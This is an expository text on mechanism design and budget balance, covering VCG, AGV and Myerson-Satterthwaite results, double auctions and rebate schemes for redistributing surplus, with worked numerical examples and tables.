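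The payments raised total payoffs in simulations of random polymatrix games, including one with 64 agents. The theory guarantees that the agents come close to a self-enforcing equilibrium in at least one round, but not that they stay there. The agents follow the payment rule automatically, so the simulations do not show whether a selfish owner would turn it off.

In *Paying to Do Better* (2024), Yoav Kolumbus, Joe Halpern and Éva Tardos studied learning agents whose owners decide what payments the agents will make to one another. They found that in a broad class of games, self-interested owners benefit from letting their agents pay others, and that this often improves everyone's payoff. In auctions, however, the payments led the agents to collude, and the seller received little revenue.

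Payments between agents can balance even when the agents' gain comes from someone outside the scheme. For example, suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8, and the winner pays the loser's bid. If both bid honestly, the seller gets 8. If the first bidder pays the second bidder 2 to bid nothing, both bidders are better off and the seller gets nothing. Charness and colleagues likewise warn that firms could use promises of this kind to restrict competition.

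### Do people make the right offers?

In Andreoni and Varian's experiment, letting players make offers roughly doubled cooperation, though players still often defected. Bracht and colleagues report that cooperation rose from one third to two thirds, while Charness and colleagues give the increase as 26% to 50%.

Charness and colleagues then ran three other prisoner's dilemmas, with 16 people in each of nine sessions. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners. Cooperation was between 11% and 18% without offers and between 43% and 68% with them. (The researchers recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science, so other people might do less well.)

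These games were harder than Andreoni and Varian's because mutual defection often remained an equilibrium after suitable offers. Even when players made offers that should in theory lead to cooperation, both cooperated in only 54%, 60% and 29% of cases in the three games.

Generous offers produced more cooperation than the theory predicts. When both offers exceeded what the recipient would gain by defecting, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher than when at least one offer only just matched that gain. Charness and colleagues liken offering the bare minimum to offering nothing in a bargaining game, because the recipient can punish the stingy player at no cost. Players also cooperated more when the two offers were equal. Offering only the theoretical minimum may therefore be a mistake.

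### Payments between agents against Falkinger's scheme

Bracht and colleagues tested both Falkinger's scheme and direct offers on pairs of students playing the same game. Each pair played 20 rounds without a scheme and then 20 with one. Fifteen pairs could make offers, 12 had Falkinger's scheme at a rate of 1/3, and 15 had it at 9/19, just below the critical rate of 1/2.

In the rounds with offers, each person first chose what share of the other's contribution to pay, and then both chose how much to contribute. At the efficient total of 40, the last point contributed is worth half a point of private consumption to each person. In the predicted equilibrium, each therefore offers to pay half of the other's contribution and both contribute 20. The table shows the average total per pair.

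| Rounds | No scheme (pairs later given offers) | Offers | Falkinger, rate 1/3 | Falkinger, rate 9/19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 20 | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| 1–5 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 52.2 |
| 6–10 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 47.1 |
| 11–15 | 29.2 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 42.8 |
| 16–20 | 24.4 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 39.0 |

Under Falkinger's scheme, total contributions ended close to the predicted total at both rates, while under the offers they ended about a fifth below the predicted total. Compared with the same stage of the rounds without a scheme, the offers made a statistically significant difference only in the last five rounds, when they raised the total by about 7. Their effect did not differ significantly from that of Falkinger's scheme at the lower rate.

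However, the higher contributions at 9/19 were not always better, because any total above 40 is wasteful. In the first ten rounds, the average total with offers was closer to 40. Participants also lost little by failing to work out the best strategy, since moving from the equilibrium without a scheme to the efficient outcome raises each person's payoff only from 140 to 145.

Bracht and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Participants found the offers harder to understand because they had to make two decisions and think ahead from the first to the second. The game may also lack the supermodular property that helps people settle on an equilibrium. Finally, weak incentives may crowd out people's willingness to cooperate for its own sake without giving them a strong enough new reason to cooperate.

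In a later experiment, Bracht (2010) studied a trust game in which one player could offer to pay the other to cooperate. When an efficient outcome was possible, pairs reached one two thirds of the time, but he found evidence that crowding out and concerns about fairness both distorted the incentives.

The arithmetic of the two schemes points to a further reason. If both people offer the same share s, person i's private consumption is

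c_i = 50 − g_i + s(g_i − g_j)

This is Falkinger's scheme with a rate of s, except that the players choose the rate themselves. In the predicted equilibrium they choose 1/2, the critical rate that Falkinger's designer has to avoid because it leaves people unsure how much to give. If they offer less to be safe, they also contribute less. Equal offers of about 37% would lead to a total of 31.7, which matches the average total in the last five rounds.

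## What does balance cost when agents' values are private?

The compensation mechanism works only if the two farms know each other's payoffs. Often only the agent knows what an outcome is worth to it, and it may have a reason to lie when asked. Suppose a town will build a bridge if residents say they value it enough, and each resident will pay a fixed share of the cost. Anyone who values the bridge at more than that share has a reason to exaggerate. Suitable payments can make telling the truth each resident's best choice, but they usually leave the designer with a surplus or a deficit.

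### Making honesty the best policy

In 1973 Theodore Groves published a payment rule that gives every agent a stake in the whole group's result. Each agent i reports v_i(k), the value it places on each possible outcome k. The designer picks the outcome k* with the highest total reported value, and charges agent i

t_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(k*)

The agent therefore receives everything that the others say the outcome is worth to them, less a charge h_i. This charge may depend on the others' reports but not on agent i's own. Agent i's payoff is

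v_i(k*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(k*) − h_i

Agent i cannot change h_i, so it wants the outcome that maximises its true value plus the others' reported values. If it reports honestly, the designer picks that outcome. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the agent's best choice whatever the others report.

The VCG mechanism sets h_i at the highest total value the others could have had if the designer had ignored agent i:

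t_i = max_k Σ_{j≠i} v_j(k) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(k*)

This is the harm that agent i's presence does to the others. It is zero unless agent i's report changes the decision.

For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo are deciding whether to build a dock that costs 90. Each will pay 30 if they build it. The dock is worth 50 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 10 to Cleo, so after paying their shares Ana gains 20, Ben gains 10 and Cleo loses 20. The total gain is 10, so they should build it.

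Without Ana, the designer would not build the dock, because Cleo would lose 10 more than Ben would gain. Ana's report leaves the other two 10 worse off in total, so she pays 10 on top of her share. Ben pays nothing extra, because Ana's gain equals Cleo's loss, so the dock leaves them no worse off as a pair. Cleo pays nothing extra because the designer would build the dock for Ana and Ben anyway.

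If Ana claimed a value of only 35, the reported total would be 85, the dock would not go ahead and she would lose her net gain of 10. Cleo would like to stop the dock, but to do so she would have to claim that it would harm her. If she reported a value of −5, she would stop it but owe 30, the amount that Ana and Ben would lose, whereas accepting the dock costs her only 20.

### Why the money cannot all go back

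Ana's extra 10 is a surplus, so the scheme is weakly balanced. Giving everyone a third of the surplus would balance it exactly, but then Ben and Cleo can both profit by lying.

With honest reports, each person gets back about 3.3. If Ben claims a value of 33 instead of 40, the dock still goes ahead, but Ana's payment rises to 17 and Ben gets back about 5.7. If only Cleo lies, claiming 5, Ana pays 15, Ben pays 5 and Cleo gets back about 6.7. If Ben and Cleo both tell these lies, the reported total is 88 and the group rejects a dock worth 10 more than it costs. The designer can safely return some of the surplus, but usually not all of it, by making each person's refund independent of their own report.

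Adding up the Groves payments shows why:

Σ t_i = Σ h_i − (n − 1)W

Here W is the total value of the best outcome. The designer pays out each agent's value n − 1 times, once to every other agent, so exact balance requires the charges h_i to sum to (n − 1)W for every set of reports. But each h_i does not depend on agent i's report, while W usually depends on all the reports together.

In an example from Levin's *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (2009), two bidders compete for one item. Bidder 1 values it at 1 or 3, and bidder 2 values it at 2 or 4. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's value.

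| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

The designer can add a charge or refund for each bidder, but the amount can depend only on the other bidder's value. Each of the four possible values appears once in the top two rows of the table and once in the bottom two, so the added amounts have the same total in both halves. The VCG payments total 4 in the top half and 3 in the bottom half, so no added amounts can cancel both totals.

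Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If agents' values can vary freely, no scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the best outcome and have transfers that always sum to zero. The proof relies on Groves payments being the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and the outcome efficient when values can lie anywhere in an interval. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) starts from this uniqueness result.

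Gaps between the possible values can make exact balance possible. If Levin's bidders had only those values, bidder 2 could own the item and offer it to bidder 1 at a fixed price of 2.5. They would trade only when bidder 1's value was 3 and bidder 2's was 2, the only case in which bidder 1 should have the item, and all the money would stay between them. The fixed price would fail if the values could be, for example, 2.8 and 2.6. Exact balance is also possible if everyone knows one member's values, because that member can take the surplus without being able to influence it.

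The surplus matters less in large groups, where one report rarely changes the decision. Hellwig (2021) shows in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that the VCG surplus for a public project shrinks towards zero as the group grows, even when a common shock affects everyone's values.

### A sale that loses money

VCG payments can also produce a deficit. Suppose a boat is worth 50 to its owner and 80 to a buyer. Without the buyer, the seller would keep a boat worth 50, so the buyer pays 50. Without the seller, the buyer would have nothing, so the seller receives the buyer's full value of 80. The designer collects 50 and pays out 80, for a loss of 30.

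The trade creates a gain of 30 and needs both people. VCG gives each of them everything their presence adds, so it pays out the 30 twice. Holmstrom's team had a similar problem, because each worker needed to receive all of any extra output.

An entry fee of 15 for each trader would cover the loss in this case. But a buyer who valued the boat at only 20 would have little chance of trading and would not pay the fee. The designer doesn't know which traders expect to gain, and so cannot charge only them.

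### Asking for honesty only on average

Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a scheme in 1979 that is efficient and balances the budget exactly. It avoids Green and Laffont's impossibility because truthful reporting has to be best only on average, for an agent who expects the others to be truthful too. Economists call this weaker requirement Bayesian incentive compatibility.

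Under Groves payments, an agent receives what the outcome is actually worth to the others. The d'Aspremont-Gérard-Varet (AGV) mechanism pays the average of this amount instead, given the agent's report and the probabilities of the others' values:

ξ_i = E[Σ_{j≠i} v_j(k*)]

This reward depends only on agent i's own report. The other agents can therefore fund it in equal shares without any effect on their own incentives, as Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, set out:

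t_i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ξ_j − ξ_i

As with the balanced tax on the four farms, these transfers sum to zero whatever the agents report.

Now suppose a seller values an item at c and a buyer values it at v. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither gives any information about the other. With a fixed side payment that treats the traders alike, the AGV mechanism makes the buyer pay the seller

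1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

A buyer who values the item at v and reports r gets it with probability r and pays r²/2 plus an amount that the report doesn't affect. The buyer makes this payment whether or not the item changes hands, and a negative payment means the seller pays the buyer. Leaving out the part the report doesn't affect, the buyer's expected gain is vr − r²/2, which is highest when r equals v.

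Before learning their values, both traders expect to gain 1/12. But a buyer who knows that her value v is 0 expects to pay 1/12 and get nothing of value. A buyer with value v expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for values below about 0.41. Sellers with values above about 0.59 also expect to lose. About two in five traders on each side would therefore refuse to take part, and the payments would no longer be right for those who remained.

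The AGV mechanism suits people who commit to taking part before they learn their values, or who must take part. The designer also needs to know how likely the different values are, an assumption Hellwig finds very implausible. He proves that if people must still have reason to be honest when these probabilities change, the conflict with exact balance returns, at least for public projects with more than two people and rules that treat everyone alike.

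### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other scheme can solve the participation problem either. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- A single seller owns one indivisible item that a single buyer may want.
- The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in some interval. The two intervals overlap.
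- Both traders have quasi-linear utility and care only about their average gain, so they do not mind risk.
- Each trader knows their own value and can refuse to take part.

Under these conditions, the item cannot always go to whoever values it more unless an outsider contributes money. This holds for every kind of bargaining, including haggling and sealed offers, because a designer can reproduce the equilibrium of any bargaining game by asking the traders for their values and then making the moves they would have made. A bargaining game therefore cannot be efficient if no scheme based on honest reports is.

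The smallest average subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

∫ (1 − F_B(x)) F_S(x) dx

where F_B(x) is the chance that the buyer's value is below x, F_S(x) is the same for the seller, and the integral covers the range where the two intervals overlap. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is the integral of x(1 − x), which is 1/6. The AGV example gives the same answer. The most reluctant buyer and the most reluctant seller each expected to lose 1/12, so it would take 1/6 to persuade them both.

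The average gain from efficient trade is also 1/6 in this case, so the designer would have to put in as much money as the trade is worth.

The assumption about intervals rules out gaps between possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy.

### A test for other problems

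Krishna and Perry showed that a mechanism can be efficient, voluntary and exactly balanced, with honesty as each agent's best strategy on average, if and only if the VCG mechanism does not lose money on average. Here, VCG sets each agent's fixed charge as high as possible without making the agent leave at any value they might have.

The test works because any two schemes that make honesty the best strategy and choose the same outcomes give an agent the same average payoff, apart from a fixed amount. All efficient schemes therefore differ, on average, only in their fixed charges. VCG sets these charges as high as they can be with every agent still willing to join, so if it loses money, every other efficient voluntary scheme does too. If it doesn't lose money, the designer can start from the AGV payments, which balance exactly, and move fixed amounts between the agents until all are willing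 to join.

A sale fails the test because VCG loses v − c on every trade. Dividing scarce equipment among a company's divisions passes the test if no division already has a claim on the equipment, because VCG then never pays anyone.

Whether an efficient balanced scheme exists can depend on who owns the property. Suppose two siblings inherit a house in equal shares, and each privately values the whole house at somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A sibling who values it at 1/2 is the most reluctant to take part. VCG collects an average of 1/24 from each sibling, so an efficient balanced scheme exists. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with equal shares can divide their property efficiently in this way. If one sibling owned the whole house, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem would rule out such a scheme. The Coase theorem's conclusion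 that ownership does not affect efficiency can therefore fail when values are private.

Public projects fail the test. Cleo paid 30 for a dock worth only 10 to her, which she would not have agreed to. If Ana, Ben and Cleo could refuse to pay, VCG could charge each only the part of the cost that the other two's values did not cover. Ana would pay 40, Ben would pay 30 and Cleo would pay nothing. They would pay 70 in total towards a cost of 90, so voluntary participation turns a surplus of 10 into a deficit of 20. Krishna and Perry prove that no efficient voluntary scheme can always cover the cost of such a project.

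### How much trade is lost

A designer with no money to add has to give up some worthwhile trades. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can work out which ones.

Selling to a buyer with value v means leaving more money with every buyer who has a higher value, because each could claim to have value v. After allowing for this, the sale brings in only 2v − 1. For the same reason, buying from a seller with value c costs 2c. Each trade therefore brings in 2(v − c) − 1 on average, so the scheme breaks even only if v − c averages at least 1/2 over the trades that happen.

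If the traders exchange the item whenever v is above c, the average difference is only 1/3. If the designer rules out trades with a difference below d, the average rises to d + (1 − d)/3. This reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4, so the best scheme without a subsidy allows trade only when the buyer values the item at least 1/4 more than the seller.

That rule stops 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. The average gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, about 84% of what is possible.

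A simple bargaining game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.8, the seller asks for about 0.58, the buyer offers about 0.62, and they trade at 0.6. If v is only 0.6, the buyer offers about 0.48 and they don't trade, even though v exceeds c, because the seller asks for more than c and the buyer offers less than v. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game does better on average.

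| Scheme | When they trade | Share of possible gains | Designer's average receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | v above c | 100% | −1/6 |
| AGV, if participation is compulsory | v above c | 100% | 0 |
| Splitting the difference | v at least 1/4 above c | 84% | 0 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v above 1/2 and c below 1/2 | 75% | 0 |
| Broker who maximises profit | v at least 1/2 above c | 50% | 1/24 |

The fixed price loses more trade, but with it honesty is a dominant strategy, nobody trades at a loss, and the designer doesn't have to calculate anything from the traders' reports. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, under some technical conditions, any scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy, balances the budget exactly and protects both traders from losses must use a posted price, possibly chosen at random.

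The broker's scheme is weakly balanced too, but it destroys half the possible gains. Weak balance does not stop a designer who controls the market from restricting trade to make a profit.

### Giving up one trade in a larger market

When there are many buyers and sellers, a designer can avoid a deficit while giving up much less of the gains from trade. In 1992, Preston McAfee described an auction that does this. It ranks buyers from highest value to lowest and sellers from lowest to highest, then finds k, the number of worthwhile trades.

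Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 2, and four sellers value theirs at 1, 3, 5 and 7. Three trades are worthwhile, with a total gain of 15. VCG would charge each trading buyer 5 and pay each trading seller 6, so it would lose 3 in total.

McAfee's auction first tries a price halfway between the values of the best buyer and the best seller left out of these trades. Here those values are 2 and 7, so the price is 4.5. The seller with a value of 5 would refuse it, so the auction cancels the trade between that seller and the buyer with a value of 6, and uses their values to set the prices for everyone else. The two remaining buyers pay 6 each and the two remaining sellers receive 5 each, which leaves the designer with 2. The traders lose the gain of 1 that the cancelled trade would have produced.

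If the last seller's value were 9 instead of 7, the trial price would be 5.5. All three pairs would accept it, so they would lose no gains and the payments would balance exactly.

Honesty is a dominant strategy because people who trade never set their own price. The auction gives up at most one trade, the least valuable of the k, so it loses at most 1/k of the possible gains. The designer cannot lose money, whatever the traders report, because buyers never pay less than sellers receive. With only one buyer and one seller, though, cancelling the only trade loses all the possible gains.

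### From balance on average to exact balance

If the agents' values are independent, the designer can often turn balance on average into exact balance in every case without losing efficiency. Börgers and Norman (2005) prove in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints* that the two kinds of balance are equivalent when values are independent and agents decide whether to join after learning their own values.

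For example, suppose agent 1's value is equally likely to be high or low, and agent 1 pays 6 when it is high and 2 when it is low. Agent 2 always receives 4, so the designer gains 2 half the time and loses 2 the other half. The designer can instead give agent 2 whatever agent 1 pays. Agent 2 still receives 4 on average and cannot influence the amount, so neither agent has any reason to behave differently.

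The general method starts with T_i, the average transfer agent i makes given its own report. Let S be the scheme's average surplus. The new transfers are

t_i = T_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (T_j − E[T_j]) − S/n

These payments always sum to zero. The middle term spreads the unpredictable part of each agent's payment among the others, and it averages to zero whatever agent i's value is. The last term gives everyone an equal share of the average surplus. Each agent therefore has the same incentives as before and is at least as willing to join. In *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, Bei, Li and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to treat weak balance on average and exact balance in every case as the same restriction.

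The method can fail if the agents' values are correlated. In the example, suppose that agent 1's value is high 80% of the time when agent 2's is high, but only 20% of the time when agent 2's is low. When its own value is low, agent 2 would then expect to receive only 2.8, and might refuse to join a scheme that it would have accepted for a guaranteed 4.

Even when agents' values are independent, the method moves risk from the designer to the agents. It works only if they do not mind the risk and can afford the payments. Because it preserves only their average payoffs, it does not guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy or that no agent ever loses. This is why it does not contradict Green and Laffont's result.

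Related values can also make efficiency easier to achieve, because the designer can learn something about one agent from the others' reports. In 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how to use this by adding what amounts to a bet on the other agents' reports. An honest agent breaks even on the bet on average, but one who lies loses money. According to Hellwig, such bets can often produce efficient public projects with voluntary participation and a budget that balances on average. He leaves open whether the budget can also balance in every case for the projects he studies, and warns that the bets tend to be very sensitive to errors about the agents' beliefs.

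### Limiting the deficit

A designer with some money can accept a deficit but try to keep it small. Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024), in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, do this when each agent's possible values form a known, finite list. They solve a shortest-path problem to find the most each agent can pay without having a reason to lie or leave. In most of their random examples, this method needed less money than the best VCG mechanism.

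The saving comes from the gaps between possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. VCG charges the buyer 1 and pays the seller 3, losing 2 on each trade. Kinoshita and colleagues' method charges the buyer 3 and pays the seller 1, making a profit of 2. At these prices the traders are only just willing to trade, so a small mistake about their values could make them refuse.

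When values can lie anywhere in an interval, the average deficit is fixed, so Le and colleagues minimise the largest possible deficit instead. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, VCG loses 1/6 on average but can lose as much as 1. Their "competitive pivot mechanism" reduces the maximum loss to 1/4.

It starts with the VCG payments and adds a fixed payment of 1/8 to each trader. It then charges the buyer any amount by which the seller's value is below 1/2, and charges the seller any amount by which the buyer's value is above 1/2. Each charge averages 1/8, so the charges offset the fixed payments on average. They are highest when the designer would lose most under VCG. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.1, the designer loses 0.8 under VCG, but the two charges of 0.4 recover all of it, leaving a loss of only the 1/4 in fixed payments.

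| What the scheme guarantees | Average deficit | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is dominant and no trader ever loses (VCG) | 1/6 | 1 |
| Honesty is dominant and no trader expects to lose (competitive pivot) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Honesty is best on average and no trader expects to lose (AGV with a subsidy) | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Le and colleagues find that the gap between the lowest possible maximum deficit and the average deficit shrinks exponentially as the number of traders grows.

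If the traders commit before learning their values, the designer can leave out the fixed payments of 1/8. The scheme then never runs a deficit, honesty is still a dominant strategy, and every worthwhile trade still happens. Each trader expects to gain 1/24 when joining, and the designer keeps 1/12 on average. Jagadeesan and Tordjman showed in 2025 that a scheme of this kind works whenever the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's.

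### What a small subsidy can buy

Without a subsidy, the uniform example loses only 16% of the possible gains, but other cases lose more. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that one buyer and one seller with independent values can always keep at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher share is guaranteed. Earlier results had placed the guaranteed share between 32% and 74%.

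In the worst case, the seller may have the lowest possible value and the buyer may have the highest. When both do, their trade brings in spare money, which pays for trades where only one of them has an extreme value. No money is left for the remaining trades, which account for nearly half of the possible gains.

These figures are for the best scheme for the particular probabilities, and that scheme may be complicated. A simpler rule is to toss a coin and let the winner make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform example, this rule keeps 75% of the gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues report that other researchers have proved it guarantees about 37%, and have found cases where it keeps less than 44%.

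Bei and colleagues extended the guarantee of one half to markets with many buyers and sellers, including markets where only some pairs can trade. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends it to a general class of markets in which traders can have separate values for different goods.

Better guarantees are possible if the designer knows more about the values. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, found an exact guarantee of about 72% for buyers with a "monotone hazard rate", roughly meaning that very high values are not too common. If the buyer and the seller each have only two possible values, the guarantee is 8/9. It falls towards 4/5 as the seller has more possible values.

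Bei and colleagues also calculated how much a subsidy raises the guaranteed share. A subsidy worth 1% of the possible gains raises it from 50% to at least 56.6%, and one worth 10% raises it to about 73.5%. Only a subsidy as large as the possible gains guarantees full efficiency.

The same pattern appears in the uniform example once the money has a cost. If raising one unit costs society 1 + λ, a trade is worth its gain of v − c plus λ times the money it brings in, which is 2(v − c) − 1. The designer should therefore allow a trade whenever

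v − c ≥ λ/(1 + 2λ)

If λ is 0.2, the minimum difference is 1/7. The designer then spends about 0.05 on average, less than a third of what full efficiency requires, and the traders keep about 94% of the possible gains. If λ is 1/2, the minimum difference is 1/4, and the traders need no subsidy. Full efficiency is worth paying for only if λ is zero.

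## What can be done with money left over?

Three housemates own a car, and all of them want it on Friday night. It is worth 10 to Dan, 8 to Eve and 5 to Finn. Under the VCG mechanism, Dan takes the car and pays 8, which is what Eve would have gained without him. In an ordinary auction the seller would keep the 8, but here there is no seller. If the money leaves the house, the car goes to the person who values it most, but the housemates gain only 2 in total. Drawing lots would be better, with an average total gain of 7.67.

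Weak balance requires only that the designer not lose money, so the group can keep any surplus. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) gives several examples of groups that would want to do this, including people sharing a car, astronomers sharing a telescope and researchers sharing a supercomputer.

### When destroyed money is a real loss

Whether the 8 is wasted depends on who receives it. If the housemates give it to a charity, the charity gains what they lose. A government that receives it can cut other taxes and save taxpayers 8(1 + λ), which may be more than the money is worth to the housemates.

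Even burning the banknotes would do society very little harm. The housemates would lose 8 of spending power, but everyone else's money would buy slightly more because less would be in circulation. Studies of these schemes treat the surplus as waste because they count only the participants' welfare.

Unlike money, time and effort can't be passed on to someone else. If the housemates gave the car to whoever queued longest, the hours they spent in the queue would be lost.

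Burning the surplus can also let a group run a scheme without a trusted organiser. Cavallo shows that this works for his scheme if the members can announce their values simultaneously and destroy the surplus in public, as long as no single member can block the result but all the others together can block it.

### Returning the money without inviting lies

Giving each housemate a third of the 8 would give them a reason to lie, as it did with the dock. Guo's (2009) lecture *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions* points out that people could increase their rebates by bidding more. If Eve bids 9.9 instead of 8, Dan pays 9.9 and her share rises from 2.67 to 3.3. If she misjudges and outbids Dan, she pays 10 for a car worth 8 to her, and she gets it even though Dan values it more.

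Cavallo's rule keeps each agent's rebate independent of that agent's own report. For each agent i, it holds the other agents' reports fixed, finds the lowest revenue VCG could raise under any report from i, and pays i 1/n of that amount, where n is the number of agents. For a single item, the lowest revenue is the second-highest bid among the other agents, because that would be the price if i bid nothing.

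| | Value | Payment for the car | Second-highest bid among the others | Rebate | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5/3 | 11/3 |
| Eve | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Finn | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

The rebates add up to 6, so 2 remains and the housemates gain 8 in total. Finn receives more than Eve, but she cannot get his rebate by bidding less than he does, because the other two bids would still be 10 and 5. The scheme never runs a deficit because no rebate can exceed 1/n of the actual revenue.

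In general, the amount left over is

(2/n)(V₂ − V₃)

where V₂ and V₃ are the second- and third-highest bids. With a fourth housemate who values the car at 4, only 1.5 of the 8 would remain. If Eve and Finn both valued it at 8, nothing would.

However, the housemates need a fixed list of members. Otherwise, Finn could add an imaginary housemate who bids 0 and collect two rebates of 2 instead of one of 2.67.

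### Guaranteeing a larger rebate

Cavallo's rule does worst when only two people want the item. The third-highest bid is then zero, so the top two bidders get no rebate and 2/n of the payment is left over. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, independently found the rebates that make the worst case as good as possible.

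For four bidders, we can work out these rebates from cases where everyone bids either 0 or 1. If fewer than two people bid 1, the price is 0 and there is nothing to return. Otherwise the price is 1. Let r₂ be the rebate for someone when two of the other bids are 1, and r₃ the rebate when all three are. The total rebates are then:

- 2r₂ if two people bid 1
- 3r₂ + r₃ if three people bid 1
- 4r₃ if all four bid 1

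To return at least a share K of the revenue in every case, the designer must set r₂ to at least K/2 for the first case and r₃ to at least K/4 for the last. The rebates in the middle case then total at least 7K/4. They cannot exceed the price of 1, so K can be at most 4/7.

Rebates of r₂ = 2/7 and r₃ = 1/7 achieve this. For any other bids, each person receives 2/7 of the second-highest of the other people's bids, minus 1/7 of the third-highest. The same guarantee holds because any list of bids is a weighted sum of the simple cases.

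With n bidders, the largest share that can remain is

(n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

In a large group, each extra bidder roughly halves it.

| Bidders | Largest unreturned share, Cavallo's rule | Largest unreturned share, worst-case optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 40% | 26.7% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 25% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.004% |

With three bidders the two rules are identical, so the housemates cannot get a better guarantee than Cavallo's. With two bidders, neither rule can return any money.

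A rule with a better guarantee can still return less money in some cases. If four people bid 10, 8, 5 and 4, Cavallo's rule returns 6.5 and the worst-case optimal rule returns 5. If all four bid the same, Cavallo's rule returns everything and the worst-case optimal rule returns 57%. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Cavallo's rule leaves less money unreturned on average than the worst-case optimal rule with four to six bidders, and more with eight or more.

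The worst-case optimal rule sometimes returns more money than Cavallo's rule, although Cavallo claimed that no other rule that treats everyone alike and keeps the good properties of VCG ever could. If the four bids are 10, 8, 5 and 0, the worst-case optimal rule returns about 6.71, while Cavallo's returns 6.5.

### When little or nothing can go back

Rebates work well for a single item because only one person can have it. When there are several identical items and each person wants one, how well rebates work depends on how scarce the items are. Moulin finds that if there are clearly fewer than half as many items as people, the unreturned share shrinks exponentially as the group grows. If there are clearly more than half as many, no voluntary scheme that always picks the right winners can make that share disappear, however large the group.

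Suppose three people each value an item at 10 and there are two items. The price is the lowest of the three values, so both winners pay 10 and nobody gains anything. Cavallo's rule returns nothing, because the price would have been zero if any one of the three had bid zero.

Moulin shows that a scheme can return more of the money if participation is compulsory. Suppose three people bid for two identical items and each values an item at 10, so the two winners pay 20 in total. Each person's rebate is 3/5 of the lower of the other two bids, minus 1/5 of the higher. Everyone gets back 4, so 12 of the 20 returns to the group. But if one person values an item at 10 and the other two value it at 0, each of those two has to pay 2 and gets nothing of value.

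Returning money is harder still in public projects. When Ana, Ben and Cleo decided on the dock, Ana paid an extra 10, and Cavallo's rule could not return any of it. Nobody would have paid extra if just one person's value had been different, at 20 for Ana, 50 for Ben or 30 for Cleo, so the lowest possible revenue is zero for each of them. Guo and Conitzer find a similar problem in auctions where a second unit may be worth more to a bidder than the first, as with a pair of shoes. In the worst case, no set of rebates improves on plain VCG.

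Yi, Wang and Li (2018) prove a more general limit in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*. If agents can have any values, positive or negative, a scheme that is efficient, makes honesty a dominant strategy and uses no outside money cannot keep its waste within a set limit. This holds even if the limit depends on how much each agent values the chosen outcome. For identical items that nobody dislikes, such a scheme can limit waste to a share of the items' value, but not to a fixed amount of money, because the surplus grows with the bids.

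### Giving up some efficiency instead

A group can return all the money if it sometimes lets the item go to someone other than the person who values it most. In *A budget-balanced, incentive-compatible scheme for social choice* (2004), Faltings proposed leaving one agent out of the decision and giving that agent the whole surplus. The organiser picks this agent at random or in rotation, without looking at the reports. The excluded agent has no reason to lie because it cannot affect the surplus, and the others face ordinary VCG payments.

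If the housemates exclude Dan, Eve gets the car and pays him 5. If they exclude Eve, Dan gets the car and pays her 5. If they exclude Finn, Dan gets the car and pays him 8. The money stays in the house each time, so the total gain is whatever the car is worth to the person who gets it. If they choose whom to exclude at random, the total gain averages 9.33.

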